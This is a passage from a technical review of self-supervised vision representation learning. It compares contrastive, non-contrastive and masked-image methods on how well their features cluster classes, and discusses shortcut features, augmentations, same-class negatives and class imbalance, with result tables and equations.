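Negatives give no consistent advantage. On data far from ImageNet, the three ResNet-50s trained by comparing views (MoCo v3, DINO and VICReg) all beat the supervised one by about the same amount. On data like ImageNet, MoCo v3, the only one of the three that uses negatives, is ahead of DINO and VICReg with a ResNet-50 but behind DINO with a ViT-B. MAE is far behind all the other methods. On ImageNet itself, its ViT-B scores 23, compared with 57 for MoCo v3, 64 for DINO and 75 for the supervised transformer. On MNIST, MAE scores 56, barely above the 54 that Lowe and colleagues got by clustering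 raw pixels.

Supervised pretraining leads on datasets close to ImageNet and trails on distant ones. Both differences are statistically significant, but the tests treat five encoders scored on the same dataset as independent results. The encoders are also public models trained with different recipes, so differences of a few points between MoCo v3, DINO and VICReg may have nothing to do with the loss.

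These scores also do not measure compactness directly. Before clustering, Lowe and colleagues compressed the features of most of the trained encoders to 50 dimensions with UMAP, which improved the clustering. UMAP is designed to keep neighbours together but does not preserve distances, so a high AMI indicates that neighbouring images tend to share a class. This is closer to what a nearest-neighbour vote measures than to what CDNV measures.

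The silhouette score can also mislead when researchers compute it on the clusters they found instead of the true classes. Computed this way, it needs no labels, and it correlated strongly with AMI across datasets. But on photographs of house numbers, the clusters had ordinary silhouette scores and an AMI close to zero. The images had grouped by the colour and font of the digits, not by which digit they showed.

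#### The same objective in two architectures

DINO was the best of the self-supervised methods with a ViT-B and the worst with a ResNet-50. Lowe and colleagues suggest that a transformer trained with DINO learns to attend to the object rather than the background, which a ResNet cannot do in the same way.

They tested this with images that combine an object with a new background, taken either from a photograph of the same class or from a random one. With random backgrounds, AMI fell by 11 points for DINO's transformer, 15 for the supervised one and 21 for MoCo v3's. Among the ResNets, it fell by 16 points for DINO, 12 for MoCo v3 and 11 for the supervised network. DINO's objective was therefore associated with greater resistance to misleading backgrounds in the transformer but not in the ResNet.

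It is less clear why DINO's transformer does better than MoCo v3's. Caron and colleagues found that DINO's transformer features contain the outlines of objects. But they also say that these outlines seem to emerge across self-supervised methods, so the outlines alone can't explain the difference.

### What fine-tuning with labels changed

Lowe and colleagues also fine-tuned the self-supervised encoders on ImageNet's labels and clustered the features again. Each cell gives the AMI before and after fine-tuning, averaged over clustering methods.

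| AMI (%) | ImageNet | Car models | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3, ResNet-50 | 47 → 69 | 11 → 22 | 57 → 59 | 82 → 58 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 44 → 69 | 13 → 21 | 43 → 57 | 70 → 67 |
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | 45 → 68 | 12 → 22 | 46 → 57 | 75 → 60 |
| Supervised only, ResNet-50 | 70 | 22 | 57 | 71 |
| MAE, ViT-B | 23 → 78 | 6 → 28 | 29 → 73 | 56 → 71 |
| Supervised only, ViT-B | 75 | 24 | 76 | 73 |

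The three fine-tuned ResNets score within two points of each other on every dataset except MNIST, and within two points of a network with no self-supervised training. Supervised fine-tuning removed whatever differences the objectives had left in the arrangement of ImageNet's classes.

When MAE is excluded, fine-tuning raised AMI by 11.1 points on datasets similar to ImageNet and lowered it by 5.8 points on those very different from it. This fits the idea that self-supervised features are spread out partly because they encode many properties. Fine-tuning on labels for a thousand classes makes those classes easier to distinguish but weakens the encoding of properties that other datasets need.

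MAE improved everywhere with fine-tuning, after which it was the best of the supervised and fine-tuned encoders in every group of datasets. Its poor clusters before fine-tuning therefore did not mean that it was a poor starting point for learning the classes.

### Why negatives may be replaceable

Simple algebra helps to explain why methods with and without negatives end up so close. Let $z_i$ be the output for image $i$ and $z_{ik}$ its $k$-th coordinate. Then

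$$\sum_{i,j}(z_i\cdot z_j)^2=\sum_{k,l}\Big(\sum_i z_{ik}\,z_{il}\Big)^2$$

The left side sums the squared similarities between images, which the second term of HaoChen and colleagues' spectral contrastive loss penalises. The right side sums the squared overlaps between coordinates. When the outputs average zero, VICReg's penalty on coordinates that vary together covers the same overlaps, except those of a coordinate with itself. For example, the outputs (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) give 8 on both sides, and four identical outputs of length 1 give 16.

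The sums also include terms that pair each image or coordinate with itself. These terms are constant if every output has length 1 and every coordinate has the same variance. Making different images dissimilar is then equivalent to making different coordinates uncorrelated, so a loss can prevent collapse by doing either.

The equivalence is exact only for squared penalties. InfoNCE uses exponentials, so at a low temperature it mainly pushes an anchor away from its nearest neighbours, and VICReg has no similar mechanism. BYOL and DINO use neither penalty, so the equivalence does not explain their success.

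### Comparing views or filling in patches

MAE is the outlier. Its objective has no negatives and, unlike the others, doesn't train the network to produce one description of a whole image. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines how this difference affects the inside of a vision transformer, mainly by comparing MoCo v3 with SimMIM, which, like MAE, hides patches and trains the network to fill them in. Both encoders were ViT-Bs trained on ImageNet.

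A transformer updates each patch's features by adding a weighted combination of information from all the patches. The weights, called attention, can differ from patch to patch. In MoCo v3's later layers, attention reached far across the image, and nearly all patches had the same weights, which traced the outline of the object. In SimMIM, each patch's attention was mostly on nearby or similar patches.

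If every patch uses the same attention weights, the layer adds almost the same vector to each one, so the patches of an image move together through feature space. Park and colleagues measured this by comparing the spread of patches within an image with the spread between images, representing each image by the average of its patches. MoCo v3's layers greatly increased the spread between images and hardly changed the spread within them. SimMIM's layers mostly did the reverse.

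They conclude that moving images apart in this way makes them linearly separable. This can't fully explain why classes become separable, since an encoder that sends each image to its own random point also spreads images widely. The image properties that determine the spread must matter too. On ImageNet pictures with altered textures, a probe on MoCo v3's features relied more on shape than a supervised network did, while a probe on SimMIM's relied more on texture. Shape is probably a better guide to the kind of object in a photograph, so spreading images apart by shape would help separate classes.

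Linear probes on each layer were more accurate for SimMIM in the early layers and for MoCo v3 in the later ones. MoCo v3's accuracy kept rising with depth, while SimMIM's fell near the end, and even SimMIM's best layer was less accurate than MoCo v3's best. Park and colleagues attribute the fall to SimMIM's shallow prediction head, which forces the last layers of the encoder to carry out the reconstruction. MAE has a separate decoder for reconstruction.

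None of this requires negatives. Park and colleagues class DINO, which uses no negatives, as contrastive, and its attention followed the same pattern as that of MoCo v3 and a version of SimCLR. MAE and BEiT resembled SimMIM, which also predicts hidden patches. The difference is therefore between methods that match whole views and methods that predict hidden patches.

Park and colleagues also trained encoders on a weighted mixture of the two losses:

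$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{SimMIM}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{MoCo}}$$

Mixtures of the contrastive and masked-image losses gave higher linear-probe accuracy, and so better linear separability, than either loss alone. With $\lambda=0.2$, the early layers behaved like SimMIM's and the late layers like MoCo v3's. Features that help to fill in masked patches are apparently useful to the later layers.

### Adding a contrastive loss to a finished encoder

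Comparisons between finished encoders leave many differences uncontrolled. Lehner, Alkin and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Tuning*, measured the same kind of encoder before and after a short stage of contrastive training, which is closer to an experiment. They proceeded in three stages:

1. They trained a masked autoencoder on ImageNet for 800 epochs, using only crops and flips as alterations.
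2. They froze the encoder and trained a small contrastive head on its features for 20 epochs.
3. They trained the head and the upper half of the encoder together for another 20 to 80 epochs.

Their loss is a version of NNCLR, which changes SimCLR's positive pair. It looks up the anchor's nearest neighbours in a queue of 65,536 vectors from earlier images and uses one of them, $n_i$, in place of the anchor's own vector:

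$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(n_i\cdot z_i^{+}/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(n_i\cdot z_j^{+}/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i^+$ comes from the other view of the image, and the sum runs over the batch. If the anchor is the tabby and the neighbour is the black cat, the loss pulls two different cats together, so the method is no longer ordinary contrastive pretraining.

The table gives ImageNet results for ViT-L, a larger transformer than ViT-B. To measure clustering accuracy, the researchers sorted the images into 1,000 clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and paired each cluster with a class in the way that gave the highest accuracy. Clustering accuracy is the share of images whose cluster is paired with their own class.

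| ViT-L on ImageNet | MAE | After tuning, crops and flips only | After tuning, BYOL's alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (%) | 76.0 | 80.2 | 81.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour vote (%) | 60.6 | 78.0 | 79.1 |
| Clustering accuracy (%) | 14.3 | 54.9 | 56.9 |
| AMI (%) | 22.8 | 66.8 | 68.4 |
| Silhouette of the true classes | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Clustering accuracy almost quadrupled, while probe accuracy rose by four to six points. The MAE features already contained most of the linearly available class information, and tuning rearranged the features so that the distances between them reflected that information.

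Before tuning, the distances between MAE's features reflected where the animals were in a test on fifteen dog breeds. With an even larger transformer, k-means on these features grouped the dogs by whether they were indoors or outdoors, and its clustering accuracy was 18.7%. After tuning with crops and flips, accuracy rose to 94.3% in the best of 100 runs, chosen by k-means's own criterion, and averaged 87.4%.

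#### What did the work?

Lehner and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the procedure, still with a ViT-L and only crops and flips.

| Training | Linear probe (%) | Nearest-neighbour vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAE alone | 76.0 | 60.6 |
| Full contrastive tuning | 80.2 | 77.4 |
| Without first training the head | 78.5 | 68.1 |
| Without neighbours as positives | 70.6 | 40.5 |
| Both losses from the beginning, no tuning | 77.8 | 66.1 |

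Without the neighbours, the loss is an ordinary contrastive loss, and tuning with it left the encoder 5 points below the original MAE on the probe and 20 points below it on the vote. Tuning a good encoder with negatives is therefore not enough to separate classes, because whether tuning helped or harmed depended on the choice of positives.

Lehner and colleagues also used the labels to allow only neighbours of the anchor's own class. The probe then reached 83.9%, so the gain grows when more of the positives come from the right class. But neighbours can only help if the encoder already puts some images of the same class near each other. Here, MAE pretraining and the separate training of the head had already grouped images in this way.

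The harm probably comes from a shortcut in which the encoder matches two crops of a photograph by their similar colours, without recognising anything. When Lehner and colleagues trained with both losses from the beginning, the contrastive loss immediately fell about 30% lower than it did for a head that could not influence the encoder. Linear probes also predicted an image's colours more accurately from the jointly trained features, even in early layers. Supervised fine-tuning did not fully remove the effect.

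Joint training improved slightly on MAE alone, but tuning in sequence worked much better. The experiment had no control in which the encoder was tuned with the same neighbours but without negatives, so we can't tell how much pushing negatives away contributed to the gain.

### Clusters in the features and in the head's output

Weng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Clustering Properties of Self-Supervised Learning*, found that most methods form clearer clusters in the encoder's features than in the projection head's output, even though the contrastive loss acts on that output. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs. The encoder's features had a higher silhouette score and a higher adjusted Rand index, which measures how often a clustering and the labels agree about whether two images belong together, corrected for chance. BYOL and SwAV were exceptions, with good clusters in the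 head's output too. SwAV's loss assigns that output to clusters directly, which may explain its result.

Weng and colleagues tracked SimCLR, VICReg and SwAV over 500 epochs of training on CIFAR-100. Clustering in the encoder's features improved throughout, but clustering in the head's output deteriorated late in training. This deterioration occurred with VICReg, which doesn't use negative pairs, as well as with SimCLR, so negative pairs can't be the only cause.

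Only one linear layer separates the head's first hidden layer from the encoder's features. A linear probe scored nearly the same on both, but the clusters were noticeably worse in the hidden layer. Here, a linear map inside a trained network distorted the classes while barely changing linear accuracy.

#### Softening the push

Weng and colleagues used the encoder's own clusters to decide how hard to push each negative. In their method, ReSA, the program computes the cosine similarity between the features of every two images in a batch. It turns these into a table of weights $A_{ij}$ in which every row and column has the same total, and uses the weights as targets for the head's output:

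$$\ell=-\frac1m\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\log p_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the number of images in the batch and $p_{ij}$ is the share of view $j$ among the candidates for anchor $i$, as in InfoNCE. If $A$ is the identity matrix, so that each image matches only itself, the loss is exactly InfoNCE. ReSA allows different images to match partly.

In the earlier example with a tabby, a black cat and a truck, the black cat's share was 0.358. Under InfoNCE its target is zero, so the push on it is proportional to 0.358. If the encoder's features for the two cats have a similarity of 0.9, ReSA's settings give the black cat a target of about 0.12, before the program balances the rows and columns. The push is then proportional to 0.24, a third less than under InfoNCE. If the target exceeded the share, the push would become a pull. At a feature similarity of 0.6, the target would be about 0.0003, so ReSA weakens the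 push on very close neighbours and treats the rest almost as InfoNCE does.

Weng and colleagues report that ReSA beat other leading self-supervised methods on standard benchmarks and improved clustering for both fine and coarse classes. This supports the view that pushing neighbours apart removes some class structure. ReSA also carries a risk, because wrong early clusters become training targets.

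### Alterations and the source of positives

Alterations also have a large effect, and its size doesn't correspond to whether a method uses negatives. Lehner and colleagues collect figures on how much accuracy four methods lost when trained with only cropping and flipping. The comparison is rough because the NNCLR figure comes from an experiment with a ResNet-50 and shortened training, while the other three come from reports on those methods, whose training may have differed.

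| Method | Negatives? | Positive comes from | Relative loss in linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Yes | The same image | about 28% |
| Barlow Twins | No | The same image | about 27% |
| BYOL | No | The same image | about 13% |
| NNCLR | Yes | A neighbouring image | 2.1% |

SimCLR and Barlow Twins lost almost the same amount, although only SimCLR has negatives. NNCLR also has negatives but lost very little. It uses neighbours as positives, and a neighbour is a different photograph, usually with different colours, so matching by colour no longer works. Strong colour changes seem to block the same shortcut.

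Larger networks also gained less nearest-neighbour accuracy from stronger augmentation. Using BYOL's full set of image augmentations during contrastive tuning, instead of only crops and flips, raised accuracy by 9.3 points for a ViT-B, 1.1 for the larger ViT-L and 0.4 for the largest, ViT-H. Part of the ViT-B's gain may come from longer tuning, since it trained for 80 epochs with the full set and 20 with only crops and flips. The ViT-H's clustering accuracy was higher with only crops and flips (58.0%) than with the full set (54.8%).

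Strong alterations can also blur the clusters that a method relies on. Weng and colleagues varied the alterations only for the view from which ReSA computes its targets. Removing any one alteration improved clustering. Replacing the random crop with a fixed central one improved it most, but made the features substantially worse for classification. The best compromise used only random crops and flips for that view and kept the full set of alterations for the other.

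Differences in training setup make it hard to rank objectives. DINO's transformer clusters ImageNet better than MoCo v3's, but it trained on ten small crops of each image in addition to two large ones, while MoCo v3 used two views. To isolate the effect of contrast, researchers would have to hold the architecture, images, views and training length constant, and replace only the push away from negatives with another safeguard against collapse, such as VICReg's two penalties.

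## When the classes of interest are not separated

Average accuracy on ImageNet can be high even when contrastive training barely separates some classes. The differences between two classes may be too fine to help the model tell random images apart, or the augmentations may erase them. The model may also learn a more conspicuous feature instead. The loss also pushes members of the same class apart, which does more harm when classes are few or very unequal in size.

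### Fine distinctions

SimCLR falls much further behind supervised training when classifying species than when classifying scenes. Cole, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?*, pretrained ResNet-50s on a million images from each of several collections, then compared linear probes on these networks with the same architecture trained from scratch on labels.

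| Accuracy (%) | Linear probe on SimCLR features | Supervised from scratch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNat21, 10,000 species | 49.3 | 79.1 | 29.8 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 kinds of object | 64.4 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Places365, 365 kinds of scene | 50.1 | 53.9 | 3.8 |

The supervised networks were trained on every image in each collection, but this explains little of the gap. Pretraining on all 2.7 million iNat21 images raised SimCLR's score only to 50.6%.

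The three collections differ in more than the fineness of their classes, so Cole and colleagues also scored the same predictions at coarser levels. At the kingdom level, for example, a wrong species counts as correct if it belongs to the right kingdom. SimCLR and the supervised network did about equally well on kingdoms, but the gap between them widened towards species, as it did with finer labels on ImageNet and Places365. Some of this widening is unavoidable, because an easy task leaves little room for a gap. BYOL, which uses no negatives, did better than SimCLR but was still 20 points behind supervised training on species, so negatives can't explain the whole gap.

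Cole and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss groups images by overall visual similarity, because subtle features rarely help tell two images apart. In their batches of 4,096 photographs, a photograph of one sparrow would appear with an average of only 0.4 photographs of any particular lookalike species. The encoder can rule out almost all the other negatives with coarser features, and can often rule out the lookalike by its background or pose.

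Colour distortion might also erase markings that distinguish species. Cole and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because a milder version of the same decline occurs on ImageNet, the dataset for which researchers chose the alterations. That argument is not very strong, because alterations that raise average accuracy on ImageNet could still reduce accuracy on its finer classes, such as dog breeds.

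#### Pretraining on other images

Probe accuracy on iNat21 depended heavily on the pretraining images. It was 49.3% after pretraining on iNat21 itself, 37.3% after ImageNet, 29.2% after Places365 and 18.7% after satellite photographs. However, the network pretrained on ImageNet did better on mammals than the one pretrained on iNat21, probably because ImageNet has about 200 mammal categories.

Mixing collections did not help. With 250,000 iNat21 images, the probe scored 45.1%. Adding 250,000 ImageNet images lowered this to 44.4%, while adding 250,000 more from iNat21 raised it to 47.7%. Cole and colleagues suspect that varied images are easier to tell apart, so the network can distinguish them using coarser features. In a small experiment consistent with this, they drew 100,000 ImageNet images from either 200 or 1,000 classes. The 1,000-class set gave lower accuracy on species (29.0% against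 31.4%) but higher accuracy on scenes (42.9% against 39.0%).

Pretraining on similar images therefore only partly solves the problem, and the benefit levels off as more images are added. Doubling the iNat21 set from 500,000 images to a million added only 1.6 points.

Recent encoders still differ in how well they distinguish fine-grained classes. SigLIP 2, for example, nearly matched DINOv3 on ImageNet but scored 19 points lower on aircraft models. This may be partly because a caption such as "a plane taking off" doesn't train SigLIP 2 to tell one aircraft model from another, though the two encoders also differ in their data and training.

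### Alterations that erase the class

Suppose we want to tell red cars from yellow ones. Colour distortion turns some views of a red car yellow, and training with the contrastive loss makes the outputs for the yellow and red views more similar. If all views of a car get the same output, that output can't depend on the car's colour. In the graph of views, the distortion links red cars to yellow ones.

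Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) used rotation to measure this kind of loss in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*. They trained MoCo on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without random quarter turns among the alterations. They then trained linear probes to identify either an image's rotation or the object in it. The last row of the table shows their remedy, LooC (leave-one-out contrastive learning).

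| Probe accuracy (%) | Which of 4 rotations | Which of 100 objects |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo without rotation | 61.1 | 81.0 |
| MoCo, each view rotated independently | 43.3 | 79.4 |
| MoCo, both views rotated alike | 45.5 | 78.1 |
| LooC with rotation | 65.2 | 80.2 |

Rotating the views independently removed about half of MoCo's advantage over guessing, which would score 25%. In the third row, both views are rotated by the same angle, so the encoder can match them without ignoring rotation, and encoding the angle even helps to rule out negatives. Accuracy on rotation still stayed far below 61.1%, so erasure can't be the only cause of the drop. Another may be that the network was no longer trained mostly on upright images.

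LooC gives the encoder several projection heads, each with its own output space. In one space, every alteration can vary between the two views, as in MoCo. Each of the other spaces keeps one alteration the same in both views. In the colour space, the positive for a blue-tinted view of the tabby is another view with the same tint, and a view of the same tabby with a different tint is a negative. The head for that space must therefore record colour, which it can do only if the shared encoder keeps colour information. The total loss is the average of the InfoNCE losses in all the spaces.

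On a collection of 1,010 species, MoCo scored 36.2%. LooC scored 40.0% with a space for rotation and 44.0% with spaces for both rotation and colour. Joining the outputs of all the spaces into one longer feature vector raised this to 46.1%. On the 100 ImageNet classes, LooC with both spaces scored 79.2%, below MoCo's 81.0%, though the longer vector scored 81.2%.

This suggests that erased information accounts for more of the difficulty with species than Cole and colleagues allow. A gain of eight to ten points is still much smaller than their thirty-point gap, although the two papers used different species and pretraining images. There may be no single best set of alterations, since Xiao and colleagues note that ignoring colour tends to help with broad groups of animals but hurt with many birds and flowers.

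### Easier features that crowd out the class

A network can lower the contrastive loss by encoding any feature that two views of an image share and that differs between images. If one such feature is enough to identify the positive, learning others does little to lower the loss further.

To see how little information this takes, suppose that every image carries a random code of $b$ bits, which the alterations leave intact, and that an encoder records only this code. Of $M$ negatives, an average of $M/2^b$ share the anchor's code. If the rest are dissimilar enough to ignore, the average loss is at most

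$$\log\left(1+\frac{M}{2^b}\right)$$

With 510 negatives, the loss is 6.24 without a code, 2.83 with a five-bit code, 0.40 with ten bits and 0.02 with fifteen. Ten bits can therefore remove over 90% of the loss even if the encoder uses no information from the picture. Each additional bit halves the number of confusable negatives, so the batch would have to double to offset it.

Chen, Luo and Li (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, tested this by adding handwritten digits to ImageNet photographs. They copied one digit image to nine fixed places in each photograph before creating the two augmented views, so that both views would usually contain the digit. They varied the number of different digit images, up to 60,000, to control how much information the digits carried. As that number grew, linear probes on SimCLR's features became better at recognising digits and much worse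 at recognising ImageNet's objects. A network trained on the object labels was almost unaffected. Changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head made little difference.

In another experiment, they placed two digits on a blank canvas. One was always 20 pixels wide, and the other varied from 20 to 80 pixels. The table shows how well a linear probe recognised the 20-pixel digit.

| Accuracy on the small digit (%) | Other digit 20 px | 50 px | 60 px | 80 px |
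|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 39.9 |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 20.3 |
| Untrained | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.5 |

For a digit placed beside the largest one, SimCLR's features at the higher temperature were barely better than those of an untrained network. SimCLR performed well with eight digits of equal size, so the number of objects did not cause the failure. A lower temperature delayed the failure but did not prevent it.

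The effect occurs with several losses and methods. When Chen, Luo and Li added a few random bits to images as extra colour channels, accuracy fell quickly with several contrastive losses and with MoCo's queue of negatives. In preliminary tests, BYOL was affected too. A variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images, was much less affected, as we would expect if the task of matching views causes the effect.

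#### Why a low loss doesn't prevent this

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, prove that an encoder can reach the minimum loss whether it records a given feature or ignores it. They assume that there are very many negatives, and that the features are independent and each spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the output. The loss measures only whether views of one image have matching outputs and whether outputs are evenly spread. An encoder that copied only the colour feature to its output would meet both conditions perfectly, as would one that copied only shape.

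They also trained 33 SimCLR encoders on synthetic images with ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Encoders with a lower loss tended to recognise colour better and shape and texture worse. On photographs with digits pasted onto them, encoders with a lower loss tended to recognise the digits better and the objects worse, though this test had only seven encoders. Lower temperatures and harder negatives improved recognition of shape and texture but made recognition of colour worse, so they changed which features the network represented poorly without removing the trade-off.

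Their remedy, implicit feature modification, makes the positive look less similar to the anchor by an amount $\varepsilon$ and every negative more similar by the same amount:

$$\ell_\varepsilon=-\log\frac{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}+\sum_k e^{(s_k+\varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

Here $s^+$ and $s_k$ are the similarities of the positive and the negatives to the anchor. Training uses the average of this loss and the ordinary one. The change weakens whatever feature the encoder currently relies on, which encourages it to learn another. Dividing the fraction through by its numerator shows that the modified loss equals the ordinary loss with each negative counted $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ times, or 2.7 times when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\tau$ is 0.2. The change adds no new negatives, so a strong enough shortcut should still work.

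The method improved results for colour, shape and texture at once on the synthetic images. On 100 ImageNet classes, it raised MoCo v2's probe accuracy from 80.4% to at most 81.1%. Either shortcuts barely reduce accuracy on such photographs under the usual augmentations, or the method removes few of them.

#### The preference for simple solutions

When many encoders have the same loss, the training process determines which one we get. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, attribute the outcome to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions. They analyse a linear encoder with too few outputs to represent every feature. Among the solutions with the lowest loss, the one with the smallest weights keeps the features that vary most and drops the rest. If backgrounds vary more than the features that distinguish cats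 from dogs, this solution can drop those features, although another with the same loss would keep them. Researchers have not settled whether gradient descent favours the smallest weights in problems of this kind.

According to the theory, a longer feature vector should help. Xue and colleagues added one random bit to CIFAR-100 images and widened a ResNet-18, which also lengthens its feature vector. Accuracy on the twenty superclasses rose from 23.5% at a width of 4 to 52.3% at 64 and 57.4% at 128. A wider network would probably do better even without the added bit, so only part of this gain is evidence for the theory.

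Increasing the output size does not always help. Xue and colleagues prove that class information can disappear at any output size if every image has its own irrelevant feature and the alterations disturb the class more than they disturb that feature. Longer outputs did not help on handwritten digits with 15 random bits. Adding a supervised contrastive term to the loss raised accuracy on digits with random bits from 61.2% to 79.4%, but that term requires labels.

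Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that these test images are artificial. In ordinary photographs, colour distortion blocks the shortcut of matching crops by colour, but it also makes red and yellow cars hard to tell apart. An augmentation that blocks a shortcut for some classes can therefore remove the feature that distinguishes others.

### Negatives from the same class

Pushing two cats apart does more harm when such pairs are common. The share of an anchor's negatives that come from its own class equals the frequency of that class. If class $c$ has frequency $p_c$, the average share over all anchors is $\sum_c p_c^2$. This average is 10% for ten equal classes. If one class makes up 55% of the images and nine others make up 5% each, the average is 32.5%, and the share for anchors in the large class is 55%.

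*I-Con* (2025) describes the problem of same-class negatives as worst when there are few classes. *Discovering Global False Negatives On the Fly for Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Balmaseda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as more pronounced in large datasets with many concepts. Same-class negatives make up a larger share of all negatives when there are fewer classes, which supports the first view, but their number can be large even with many classes. A queue of 65,536 negatives from ImageNet contains about 66 of the anchor's class, and a low temperature gives the closest of them extra weight. In Luthra and colleagues' experiments, removing same-class negatives reduced classification errors far more with ten classes than with a hundred, which also supports the first view.

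#### Subtracting their effect

The correction that Chuang and colleagues devised estimates what the loss would be without these negatives. Random negatives are a mixture, with a share $\eta$ from the anchor's class and the rest from other classes. The average exponential for the other classes is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}[e^{s/\tau}]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[e^{s/\tau}]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}[e^{s/\tau}]}{1-\eta}$$

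Without labels, we do not know which images belong to the anchor's class, so its other view stands in for them. In the earlier example with a temperature of 0.5, the exponentials were 4.95 for the other view of the tabby, 3.32 for the black cat and 1.00 for the truck. The two negatives average 2.16, and one of them is a cat. With half the negatives being cats, the formula gives (2.16 − 0.5 × 4.95)/0.5, or about −0.63, but the correct value is the truck's 1.00. The estimate is too low because a second view of the tabby resembles it more than another cat does. An exponential can't be negative, so the method needs a minimum value for the estimate.

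*Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) points out that the method uses the same $\eta$ for every image, and that the estimate is guaranteed to converge only if classes are equally common. If they aren't, a single value corrects too little for common classes and too much for rare ones.

*I-Con* proposes a simpler correction. After the subtraction, the shares in the loss are no longer true probabilities. *I-Con* keeps the shares unchanged and instead moves some of the target probability from the positive to other examples. This weakens the push on all negatives, without having to identify the ones that share the anchor's class.

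#### Finding and removing them

Another approach is to guess which negatives share the anchor's class. Huynh, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation*, identified them with about 40% accuracy on ImageNet, where a random guess would be right about 0.1% of the time. They either dropped these images from the negatives or treated them as positives. Classification accuracy with 1% of the labels was 5.8 points above the previous best, but this was after fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure how separable the pretrained features were.

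Choosing the most similar images within a batch is unreliable when batches are small, because a batch of 256 ImageNet photographs usually contains no other image from the anchor's class. Balmaseda and colleagues therefore compare each anchor with the whole dataset, without computing all the similarities at once. Each anchor $i$ has a threshold $\lambda_i$, and the program drops negatives whose similarity exceeds it. After each batch that contains the anchor, the threshold changes by

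$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\lambda_i-\theta\,(\alpha-q_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of negatives to drop, $q_i$ is the share of negatives in this batch that exceeded the threshold, and $\theta$ is the step size. If $\alpha$ is 1% but 3% of the batch exceeded the threshold, the threshold rises. Over many batches, it settles where about 1% of the whole dataset lies above it.

The method needs an encoder that already places some images of a class near each other, so it begins after some ordinary contrastive training. Balmaseda and colleagues report that it improves several contrastive methods, for images alone and for images with captions. But $\alpha$ is again the same for every anchor, so unequal class sizes remain a problem.

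### Unequal class sizes

Imbalance could also harm methods that have no negatives. Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, argue that SimCLR, VICReg and related methods favour features that divide the images into groups of similar size. In a collection of 90% dogs and 10% cats, with half of each photographed indoors, knowing the animal in the anchor rules out 18% of random negatives on average, while knowing whether it is indoors rules out 50%. An encoder with room for only one of these features would do better to record the setting.

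To test this, they pretrained on ImageNet with batches drawn from very few classes, while keeping every image equally likely to appear over training as a whole. Each batch had eight classes for SimCLR and two for VICReg and MSN, a method that matches masked views through learned clusters. The table shows the change in performance compared with batches drawn from 960 classes. The losses of MAE and data2vec, which predicts features of hidden patches, do not use batch statistics.

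| Change in score (points) | ImageNet | Species | Depth in street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | −11.2 | −8.0 | +1.2 |
| VICReg | −17.7 | −17.3 | −1.1 |
| MSN | −17.7 | −15.1 | −1.6 |
| data2vec | −0.8 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| MAE | −0.1 | +1.4 | 0.0 |

Classes became harder to recognise, while depth estimates hardly changed. But for SimCLR, the new batches also raised the share of same-class negatives from about 0.1% to 12.5%, so the drop may come as much from pushing same-class images apart as from the preference for equal groups that Assran and colleagues propose. VICReg, which doesn't push pairs of images apart, lost even more. This supports their explanation, though VICReg's batches were also more extreme.

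Their remedy lets MSN favour a few large groups and many small ones, as in most real datasets. They report better features after pretraining on iNaturalist 2018, where some species are much more common than others.

Rare classes in a dataset seem to do less harm than batches with only a few classes. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) compares pretraining on a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes and on a balanced version of the same size. The accuracy of a linear classifier on MoCo v2's features differed by only 0.71 points between the two, and rare classes fared about as well as common ones. Supervised pretraining lost more accuracy when the classes were unequal. The imbalance may matter little for MoCo v2 because, with a thousand classes and random batches, even the most common class may be a small part of each batch.

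Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues prove in *Neural and Minority Collapse in Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* that if one class is common enough, the best arrangement puts all the rare classes at a single point, opposite the common one. They also trained a ResNet-50 with two output dimensions on three CIFAR-10 classes. The two rare classes stayed apart when each made up 15% of the images and merged when each made up 5%.

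Nguyen and colleagues mention unlabelled data in their set-up, but in their conclusion they limit this result to the supervised setting. It therefore does not show that label-free training merges rare classes. The restriction matters because they consider only arrangements whose class means have length 1, which requires every class to have already shrunk to a point. Label-free training doesn't favour such arrangements when the positive is another view of the same image.

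### Which failures count against the general claim

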